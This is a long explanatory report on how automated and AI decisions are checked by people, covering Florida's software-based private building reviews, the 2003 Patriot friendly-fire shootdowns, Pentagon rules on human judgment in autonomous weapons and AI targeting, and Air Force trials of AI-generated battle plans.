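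Private providers must carry professional liability insurance. For projects costing up to $5 million, it must cover at least $1 million per occurrence and $2 million in total, and both figures double for more expensive projects. These minimums depend on the cost of construction, but a mistake can cause damage far above that cost, as when a $15,000 battery burns down a house. If a policy pays only for claims made while it is in force, the provider must keep it for at least five years after the work, though a poorly attached roof might not be exposed to a strong hurricane until after that period.

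The board that licenses an engineer or architect can discipline them for a careless review. This is a serious deterrent, because losing a licence means losing their livelihood. But a board usually needs a complaint before it acts, and a family with an overloaded electrical panel may not know anything is wrong.

Audits could find such problems without waiting for a complaint, but the law limits what they cover. An auditor confirms that the provider submitted a proper sworn statement and that someone carried out and recorded the minimum inspections, but may not repeat the plan review or the inspections unless the law expressly allows it. The family's battery would pass an audit because the engineer swore the statement and recorded an inspection.

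A department may audit the same provider or firm no more than four times a year, unless the official finds an immediate threat to public safety. Since 2026 it must also give five business days' notice, and work may continue in the meantime. Suppose a firm skips a required inspection on one job in 20 and each audit covers one job chosen at random. The chance that four audits find at least one skipped inspection is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. The law doesn't specify how many jobs an audit may cover, so a department could improve its chances by checking many jobs in each audit.

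Departments must publish their audit results for the previous two quarters. The first full quarter under the 2026 rules ended on 30 September. Those results should show whether private providers are completing their paperwork, but they can't show how many faults the software misses. Jobs that combine a private plan review with a city inspection would give better evidence of missed faults, because the inspectors could record each one the review should have caught.

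Officials can still stop work if a site condition poses an immediate threat to public safety, which the law defines as a code violation that could cause death, serious injury or significant property damage. They can also issue a notice of corrective action for a violation that may become a hazard once the building is in use. A separate section of Florida law lets the department revoke a permit if it finds that the construction violates the code.

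These powers are considerable, but an official can use them only after learning of a violation. Private providers must report immediate threats, but they can report only those they notice. Otherwise, the official has to learn of the violation from a tip, an accident or a floodplain review.

### Who pays if the review is wrong

The owner signs a form promising to "indemnify, defend, and hold harmless" the local government and its building staff against claims that arise from using a private provider. If the family's battery starts a fire that spreads next door and the neighbour sues the city, the family may have to pay for the city's legal defence and any damages it owes.

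The law also makes the local government and its staff immune from liability for what the owner or the private provider does or fails to do in these reviews and inspections. This makes some sense, because it would be unfair to make a city pay for an error that the law stopped it from looking for. The immunity does not clearly cover a city's own mistakes, such as losing a warning about the battery.

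On the same form, the owner declares that they have asked about the private provider's competence and insurance and are satisfied with the answers. Few homeowners can judge an engineer's competence, and the form doesn't mention software. Until 2026, the notice to the building department also had to include the provider's qualifications or résumé, but the new act removed that requirement.

The neighbour can still sue the engineer, whose insurance must cover every service performed as a private provider. The engineer has also sworn by name that the plans comply, so it is easier to identify who should be held responsible for the review than it was at Grenfell Tower. It is less clear whether the engineer or the software company should bear the cost of a fault in the program, and section 553.791 doesn't address this.

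### The case for the law and the objections

The House passed the 2026 bill 109 to 0. Supporters can point out that a private provider is licensed, insured and under oath. Private firms can also take on extra work when demand jumps, such as after a hurricane damages thousands of roofs.

The law firm Adams and Reese writes in *Florida HB 803 Beyond the 7500 Exception* that the changes will "significantly reduce waiting times" for permits. On commercial projects, departments must also cut the plan review or inspection part of the permit fee by at least 25 percent if the owner uses a private provider for that work. The cut must be at least 50 percent if the provider does all the plan review and all the inspections. A department that doesn't reduce the fee forfeits all fees for the project.

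Local governments were less enthusiastic. The Florida League of Cities marked the bill "Oppose" in its *March 6 FLC Legislative Bill Summaries* (2026). The Florida Association of Counties warned in *New State Rules Standardize Building Permits and Expand Private Inspection Options* (2026) that the bill might "reduce local discretion in inspection oversight", but it welcomed the decision to leave floodplain powers with the counties. Adams and Reese, though confident about waiting times, also say that the changes significantly reduce local departments' oversight.

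The strongest objection to the law on software reviews is that the state removed officials' power to check those plans only a year after allowing the software. If officials could still check even a random sample, they could have measured how often the programs were wrong. A building department must now accept a program's results, though it may not know which program was used. It is also barred from discouraging owners from using private providers, so an official who doubted the software would have to be careful about saying so.

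The need for speed does not fully explain the ban. The same 2026 act gives a city's reviewers five business days to decide on electrical or roofing permits for an existing house if the work is worth less than $15,000. The city could check the family's $14,000 battery under the same five-day limit that applies after a private review. For a $16,000 battery, the city's reviewers may take up to 30 business days. The legislature could have shortened that deadline too, although departments would probably have needed more staff to meet it.

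## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and American rules on human judgment in weapons

A building official in Florida has at least five business days to respond to an application, while the crew of a Patriot battery, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, may have about one minute to respond to a threat. The battery's radar tracks whatever is flying nearby, and its computer classifies each object as, for example, a friendly aircraft or an incoming missile. The crew can set the system to wait for a person to order each launch, or to launch on its own unless a person stops it.

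During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three men aboard.

### One minute to decide

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry had the aircraft's flight recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board's findings.

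As the pilot began his descent, the Patriot computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar and would have threatened the battery itself. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they drew on models from all over the world, and the descending jet met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

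The next safeguard was IFF ("identification friend or foe"), in which a radio on the aircraft answers a coded challenge. The battery's equipment for the encrypted version, Mode 4, was working, but the Tornado did not reply. Coalition aircraft over Iraq also used an unencrypted version, Mode 1, but the battery did not have the Mode 1 codes loaded. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not show in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working. The navigator later checked the switches, but he could not tell from them whether the set had power.

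The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, which their rules of engagement allowed in self-defence. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The fault in the Tornado's IFF affected both pieces of evidence the crew had, the unanswered IFF challenge and the missile symbol on the screen, because the computer counts a missing reply when it classifies a track as a missile. Mode 1 would have given the battery a second way to get a reply, and the board believed that the missing codes made the accident more likely. But if the power failure disabled the whole IFF set, Mode 1 would not have produced a reply either.

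A shortage of radio equipment also weakened more than one safeguard. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of air traffic that would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The same shortage may explain why they had trouble getting the Mode 1 codes. Some of the failures behind the accident probably had the same cause, although The Cove, an Australian Army website, makes them sound like separate bad luck by comparing the accident to holes lining up in several slices of Swiss cheese.

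The board found that the crew were fully trained, although The Register (2004) described the American troops as inexperienced. The training itself was at fault. It taught crews to react quickly, engage early and "trust the Patriot system", and it focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. The US Army had thus taught its crews automation bias, a term that usually refers to a habit people fall into.

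The board made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF fails and closer coordination between airspace planners and those who run operations. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should answer an IFF challenge after take-off and that every kind of IFF failure should trigger the cockpit warning. The ministry was carrying these out by May 2004. But the US Army controlled the computer's criteria and the crew's training, so the British board could only send its report to the American investigators and ask liaison officers to follow up.

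### The second aircraft

On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy as he returned to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. US Central Command, which ran the war, later found that the system had misidentified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the launch in *Army of None* (2018). In his account, the screen showed an incoming missile and the crew received an order to bring the launchers to readiness. Nobody had ordered them to fire, and the people involved thought they were still preparing for that decision. But the system was in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready was enough to send the missiles.

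The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record and published a summary in January 2005. By its count, the batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two aircraft lost in that many sorties is a tiny error rate, but if the batteries fired only at those two aircraft and the nine missiles, nearly one target in five was friendly. Real threats were rare, as code violations are in a set of building plans, so even a low rate of false alarms produced a high share of wrong shots.

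The panel found that Mode 4 IFF had performed poorly, as it had in training exercises, and that air defence units were badly connected to one another. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. It wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

The Army changed some of its software and procedures, but John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, was not satisfied with the training. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. This seems right, and it applies to any arrangement in which a person may veto a machine, because the veto is only as useful as that person's ability to tell when the machine is wrong.

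### How armed forces divide a decision

Armed forces try to avoid single points of failure by splitting the decision to use force. In American air defence, one commander can have the authority to declare a track hostile and another to order a shot. Standing orders also set how certain a crew must be before firing. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a direct order.

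Self-defence is the exception to all of this, because a crew under attack may not have time to ask permission. When the Patriot computer reported a missile heading for the battery, the crew gained the authority both to identify the target and to engage it. A mistaken identification by the computer therefore also removed the safeguard meant to catch such errors.

Rules of engagement set when and against whom a force may use weapons. They can stop a crew from doing what its commander has not allowed, but the Patriot crew followed its rules. Lawyers review new weapons before a force uses them and advise commanders on planned strikes. Their advice depends on the facts they are given, so a lawyer could have correctly advised that the intended target in Belgrade was lawful without noticing that the coordinates were wrong.

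The strictest division applies to nuclear weapons. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with an American nuclear weapon or its critical components. At least two authorised people must be present, each able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second centre must also send the command.

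The two-person rule protects well against one person acting alone, whether out of malice or confusion. It protects much less against a mistaken order, because both officers receive the same message and check it in the same way. The rule also does not apply to the president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision, and in December Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's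 nuclear orders. None of these commitments includes a means of verification. The 2022 American wording is the most demanding because it covers the information that reaches the president. But an officer who passed on a computer's warning of an attack without being able to examine it would arguably still count as a human in the loop.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

For other weapons, the main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in 2012. The 2023 revision lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group of officials, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits.

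The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the directive does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, though many people believe it does. The directive sorts weapons by what the human operator does.

| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous ("in the loop") | A person | A missile that guides itself to a target someone has chosen |
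| Human-supervised ("on the loop") | The weapon, while a person watches and can stop it | A Patriot battery on automatic |
| Fully autonomous ("out of the loop") | The weapon, with no further human action | A drone that searches an area and attacks what it recognises |

All of them must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level differs between weapons and situations. "Judgment" can cover broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require a person to steer it or approve each shot.

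The testing requirements are more specific. A weapon must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and it must stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the engagement or get input from the operator. Operators need training in what the system can and cannot do, and displays they can readily understand. If the system's operation changes, for instance through machine learning, it must be tested again.

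Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and three before deployment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for "urgent military need", though the law now requires the department to tell Congress about any waiver. The directive exempts from this review some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery in automatic mode could well qualify, depending on what it was defending.

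These rules address several of the faults found in 2003, especially training that taught crews to trust the computer but not what its weaknesses were. But senior officials approve a type of weapon, much as the certificate at Grenfell Tower covered a type of cladding panel. Their review in Washington may miss problems that arise in the field, such as a battery arriving in Kuwait without its radios.

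Outsiders cannot see how strictly officials apply the standard. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon.

### Software that recommends targets

Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, mines and anything that is not a weapon system, so it doesn't cover most decision-support software. Suppose a program searches satellite images, picks out a building and recommends a strike. An officer approves it, and an aircraft drops a bomb that guides itself to the coordinates as intended. The bomb is semi-autonomous because a person formally selected the target. The directive's testing rules apply to the bomb but not to the program that picked out the building.

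*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that when software runs the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, the department should treat that chain as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours an update over a complete rewrite. Bringing targeting software under the directive would probably help, since the department would have to test it in realistic conditions and retest it after changes. But these tests would not catch an outdated address in data the software receives later, so each target would still need its own check.

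### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue it and required annual reviews afterward to keep up with advances in AI. The updated directive must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command.

The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires testing, and requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, defining "controllable" as allowing people to monitor a system and take corrective action. Commanders remain accountable. The memorandum does not use the words "human judgment", the standard on which Directive 3000.09 is based. The department may still keep that standard, but the president has not told it to.

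A week later, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, both from autonomous weapons and from the recommendations of AI decision-support systems (Gallego, 2026). He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded system into killing allied soldiers or civilians, hoping that the host country would then expel American forces. The Patriot inquiries had not needed to consider this danger.

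The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, and the department does not appear to have published an update by early December. It could have issued one without announcing it, as it did when it revised its targeting doctrine. The law requires the defense secretary to tell Congress's defense committees, but not the public, about any change to the directive within 30 days. Until a new version appears, the 2023 text is the best available guide to the rules.

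The department has moved faster on the weapons themselves. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone programmes together. The command is supposed to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once in use. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early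 stage. But the office that helps teach the principles across the department had filled only three of its 10 authorised positions by February, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the others.

### The new targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures American forces use to decide what to strike. The latest public edition dates from 2018 and includes vetting, validation and a no-strike list. Bloomberg reviewed the new text, and NDTV published its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

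A new chapter on the future says that humans currently initiate actions, and predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Humans would then veto actions instead of approving them, like a Patriot crew whose system is on automatic. The chapter also says that the speed of war and progress by adversaries may require completely autonomous systems. These predictions do not permit the use of such systems now, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

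The doctrine also warns the military against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and says that automation does not replace human thinking. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but, according to Bloomberg, does not supply them. It adds material on reducing harm to civilians, though it is unclear whether this reflects lessons from the war with Iran, including the strike on a school in Minab.

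The doctrine suggests that AI could quickly compare target data from several platforms to confirm that it is correct. This would help if the platforms collected their data separately, but could do harm if they shared a source, as the databases did at Belgrade. Several targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg that software could compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. This is a better idea because the information comes from outside the military's own files.

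### A stricter rule for computer code

The Pentagon has set more specific rules for AI that writes software. An instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026).

The instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". Developers must check it for logical errors, subtle bugs, security weaknesses and safety implications before using it. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* adds that the code must pass the same or similar tests as code written by hand. Teams must also record which AI models and versions they used, a step that Florida's law on software plan reviews does not require.

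If an AI tool rewrote the Patriot computer's criteria for recognising a missile, a person would therefore have to examine the new code before the Army used it. Directive 3000.09 has no comparable list for an officer who receives an AI-recommended target. Lack of time could explain this for incoming missiles, which arrive in a minute, whereas programmers can test code for weeks. But many targets are buildings, which commanders may choose days or months before a strike, so treating those recommendations as unverified input would be practical.

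### Judgment or formality

Military leaders say that people already make the decisions. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, retired General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts. He favours using AI to help select targets because it can process far more of that information. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Commanders set the objectives, approve the targets and answer for the results, so on this view software gives them better information but they still make the decisions.

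This is a serious argument. Adding people does not always make a decision safer, and the officers who approved the Belgrade target made their mistake without AI. A rule that required a person to approve every shot could also leave a ship defenceless against 20 missiles arriving at once, a risk that a flexible standard avoids.

Critics reply that nobody can tell when a commander has broken such a standard. Human Rights Watch (2023) said that the revised directive missed an opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the old one, and the Arms Control Association noted that it again left "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't list the evidence an officer must see. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado looked at the screen, checked for a reply and chose to fire. If that counts as human judgment, the standard would permit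 a similar mistake.

Some of the disagreement is about whether today's AI is reliable enough to need less supervision. Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon uses on classified networks, argued that AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. In early 2026 the company rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against such use. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response as "unprecedented coercive actions".

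The war with Iran shows why the standard's vagueness matters. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. That is about 21 targets an hour. Giving each target half an hour of one person's attention would take 10 or 11 reviewers on duty around the clock, which a large headquarters could easily provide. With only two on duty, each target would get less than six minutes. The declaration as reported doesn't include the number of reviewers, and staff may have prepared many of the targets long before the war, so the pace alone doesn't prove that approval was a formality.

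The Pentagon could answer much of the criticism with its own records. They should show how long officers spent on AI-recommended targets, what they looked at besides the recommendation, and how many they rejected. A very low rejection rate could mean that the software was excellent or that nobody was really checking, so the department would also need to measure how often officers caught targets the department knew were wrong.

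### The UN talks

International rules are even less settled. In 2023 the United States issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by late 2024. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Its members met in Geneva for a review conference in November 2026.

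Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any of those three could block the plan.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts now has two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The secretary-general, however, had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed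 opportunity, and one campaigner quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* accused the conference of "pushing the can down the road".

The delay probably matters less than the scope of whatever the experts write. States have not agreed on how to define a lethal autonomous weapon. If they choose a definition like the Pentagon's, based on whether the weapon selects its own target, the new instrument will not cover a program that recommends 2,000 targets to officers who approve them all.

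## The US Air Force's trials of AI-written battle plans

After choosing a target, planners still have to pick the aircraft and weapons, find a tanker to refuel the aircraft, and work out how to get past the enemy's air defences. Since 2025 the US Air Force has been testing software that produces such plans in seconds, far less time than anyone needs to check them.

### How a staff checks a plan

American planners call a candidate plan a course of action. A staff usually writes two or three, drops any that fail certain tests, compares the rest and recommends one to the commander. The main tests are suitability, feasibility and acceptability. A plan to bomb a fuel depot on an island, for example, is suitable if losing the depot would achieve what the commander wants, such as grounding the enemy's fighters. It is feasible if the force has the bombers, weapons and time to carry it out, and acceptable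 if the result is worth the likely losses and the harm to civilians.

The staff then war-games each plan that passes, move by move, usually with an intelligence officer playing the enemy. That officer might answer the raid by firing long-range missiles at the tanker, and the planners would then have to move or protect the tanker. Logistics officers work out whether there is enough fuel and ammunition, and a military lawyer advises on whether the attack would be lawful.

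Few of these steps are fully independent of the planners. Planners generally apply the three tests themselves, so if they have the wrong range for a bomber, they will probably judge an impossible plan feasible. The officer who plays the enemy may not have written the plan, but has often helped write the intelligence estimate behind it. If the estimate leaves out a missile battery, the war game will too. Logistics officers are more independent because they have their own stock records. Lawyers have separate expertise but depend on the staff for the facts. A higher headquarters may review a major plan, but its reviewers often use the same intelligence as the planners.

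The Air Force's trials involved smaller, faster decisions. An air battle manager, who directs aircraft during a fight, may have only minutes to make a plan and must do much of this checking from memory.

### Five trials in Las Vegas

The Air Force calls the trials DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In a typical trial, six companies and a team of military programmers build software for one part of a battle manager's job, often in two weeks. Battle managers work through simulated problems without the software and then with it.

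The first trial covered what a crew could do about something it had detected, such as attack or resupply it, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. The second was about choosing the best weapon for a target. In the third, the software built the rest of the plan around that weapon, adding tankers, jamming, routes and timing. A larger trial in May 2026, called MASH, linked all three tasks.

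| Trial | People alone | With software | Published quality figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Not given | "Seven-fold" faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Errors on a par with people's; one tool about 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | Best tool 97% viable; people 48% |
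| MASH, May 2026 | 50 to 60 minutes per task | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time | None |
| DASH, July 2026 | Not given | Not given | None |

The speed figures for DASH 2 differ widely. Ten plans in eight seconds is 400 times the human rate, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, told DefenseScoop the machines were 16 times faster (DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025)). One figure may describe the software alone and the other the whole job. He also said two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

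The MASH figure comes from one captain quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, the Air Force's account of the trial. He compared his crew's speed using the tools to its speed a week earlier, so some of the gain may have come from practice. After the trial, Ohlund said data analysis was still under way, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

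Accuracy matters more when tools are linked, because each tool builds on the previous one's output. If three tools are each right 97 percent of the time, make independent errors and don't correct each other's, the final plan will be right about 91 percent of the time (0.97³). If each is right 70 percent of the time, the final plan will be right about 34 percent of the time. Ohlund's team divides the process of making an executable plan into 13 steps. At 97 percent accuracy per step, about 67 percent of plans would have no errors.

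### Why the early and later results differ

In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on Ohlund's team, told reporters that the plans from DASH 2 "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud, which can hide the target from the sensor. He expected that a human would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

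Official publicity for the same trial was more favorable. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both accounts can be true, because human planners also produce unsound plans. The department estimated that one change to an algorithm would have raised a tool's validity from 70 to more than 90 percent. If a tool with 70 percent validity offered 300 options for a problem, about 90 would be unsound.

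The claim that machines did better than people dates from January 2026 and concerns DASH 3. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, quotes Ohlund as putting the best tool's plans at 97 percent "viability and tactical validity", while 48 percent of the human plans met that standard. DASH 3 set a different task, so the rise from 70 to 97 percent does not measure progress on a single test. Longer development may still have helped, as General Claude had predicted, and several of the companies had taken part before.

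Ohlund qualified the comparison in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the battle managers under stress and given them problems outside their normal training, including some about ships and electronic warfare. One participant had only two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which people tended to forget under pressure. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and reworked the written briefing so that its software could use them.

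These conditions make 48 percent a poor estimate of how well people plan when they know the job. But planners in a real war might also face unfamiliar problems and too much to read, so the software's better memory could be an advantage there. The data preparation is a harder problem to dismiss, because nobody will have tidied the messages that arrive during a battle.

The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people in general, so luck could have raised the winning tool's score. For example, if seven tools each produce sound plans 85 percent of the time and the judges look at 30 plans from each, there is about a 29 percent chance that at least one tool will score 29 or 30, which is about 97 percent or higher. The Air Force has not published the number of plans behind its figure or the other tools' scores, but luck of this kind would not explain most of the gap between 97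 and 48 percent.

Weather may explain some of it. General Claude's example from DASH 2 was a plan that ignored cloud, but the simulation in DASH 3 could not fully represent weather, so organisers manually announced effects such as closed airfields or delays, a practice called "white carding". If they never announced that cloud covered a target, a tool could make the same mistake and still receive a perfect score. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output) in DASH 3, but ignoring the weather might not count as a hallucination because it is an omission.

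The January release attributes the percentages to Ohlund, but it does not name the people who judged the plans, define "viable", or indicate whether the judges knew which plans came from software. At MASH, the battle managers acted as "expert evaluators", while the developers sat directly behind them and changed the tools in response to their comments. This is a good way to improve software but a weak way to test it, because the evaluators have helped to build what they are judging.

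For the July 2026 trial, the Air Force Research Laboratory wrote software that assessed the runs as they happened. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes the software's output as "process execution metrics" and gives no figure for the plans' viability. A common automatic measure makes trials easier to compare, but a crew's speed and smoothness do not show whether its plan would succeed.

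### Ten plans and an hour for each check

If a proper check took an hour per plan, software that produces ten plans in eight seconds would create ten hours of work for one reviewer. People working at DASH 2 speeds would write three plans in 16 minutes, and the reviewer would check them in three hours. The human-written plans would therefore be ready sooner, though there would be fewer to choose from. If the reviewer spent only three hours on the ten machine-written plans, each would get 18 minutes.

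Let h be the time a person takes to write one plan, s the time the software takes, and c the time for a check. Then:

overall speed-up = (h + c) / (s + c)

In DASH 2, h was about 320 seconds and s was 0.8 seconds. The table shows how this 400-fold advantage changes as the check gets longer.

| Check per plan | Person writes, then check | Software writes, then check | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
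| None | 5 min 20 s | 0.8 s | 400 times |
| 20 seconds | 5 min 40 s | 21 s | 16 times |
| 5 minutes | 10 min 20 s | 5 min 1 s | 2.1 times |
| 1 hour | 1 h 5 min 20 s | 1 h 1 s | 1.09 times |

An hour is too long for a battle manager in a fast-moving fight and too short for a campaign plan, but the pattern is the same for both. Even a five-minute check removes nearly all of the AI's speed advantage. The MASH captain's crew finished five or six tasks in the time one used to take, or about ten minutes per task, including any checking. Ten reviewers working in parallel could check ten plans in an hour, if a headquarters could spare ten qualified people.

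The viability figures are a stronger argument for the software than its speed. If a share v of plans is sound and the reviewer checks them one by one, finding every fault, it takes an average of 1/v checks to reach a sound plan. At one hour per check, that is about 62 minutes if 97 percent of plans are sound and 125 minutes if 48 percent are. Fewer bad plans would therefore save the reviewer about an hour, while faster writing would save only a few minutes. This estimate depends on the 97 percent figure being right, which nobody can confirm without checking plans thoroughly for a while.

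Another way to save time is to let the software decide which plans the human sees. In his interview with SIGNAL Media, Ohlund described "human-on-the-loop" planning, in which the computer recommends and ranks options and a person "will then just make some final decisions". In debates about autonomous weapons, "on the loop" means that a person can stop the weapon, but here the person still has to approve the plan. If that person sees only the top-ranked plan, the ten-hour job takes one hour, but nobody notices a better plan that the software ranked fourth or never produced.

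Ranking can also push faulty plans to the top. A tool that ignores cloud will rate an infrared-guided bomb as sufficient on its own, and may rank that plan above a sound one that also sends a radar aircraft. The more options the software generates, the more likely it is that one will look good only because of an error in the software's assumptions.

In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) point out that testing an AI tool in real conditions can at first use up the time the tool saves, and that a force in a hurry may give up the testing. They warn that commanders may then judge the tool by whether its outputs are consistent with one another, without finding out what happened on the ground.

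### Testing plans by simulation

Supporters reasonably argue that software can ease the checking burden by testing plans as well as writing them. A simulation can run each plan many times and reject those in which an aircraft runs out of fuel or two flights need the same tanker. A computer can find in seconds problems that tired people often miss. This would leave the human reviewer more time for questions about the enemy and the purpose of the attack.

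Researchers are already building tools of this kind. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes ongoing work at the Army Cyber Institute to add simulation to the systems commanders use during operations, which currently lack it. Corbett's early experiments showed both benefits and practical limits. In *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025), researchers generated plans for ground combat and evaluated them by simulation, in some scenarios fast enough to help a commander during the fighting. They left open whether other methods could then assess the simulated results.

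The main objection is that a simulation is not an independent check if it shares the planner's assumptions, even though it uses a separate method. If the planning software and the simulation both ignore cloud, the infrared-guided bomb will find its target in every run, and 10,000 runs will produce the same false pass as one. In the earlier formula for two checks, r would be close to 1 for weather faults, even if it were close to zero for fuel faults. Experiments, discussed later, can measure how often different AI models share mistakes.

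Assumptions about the enemy's behaviour are harder to test than assumptions about the weather. Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said on 30 November 2026 that the service plans to use the same AI tools for both sides in its war games (Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). If one model writes the American plan and plays the opponent, the opponent's moves may roughly match the plan's assumptions. An intelligence officer who plays the enemy after writing the estimate has the same weakness, but colleagues in the room can challenge the officer's choices.

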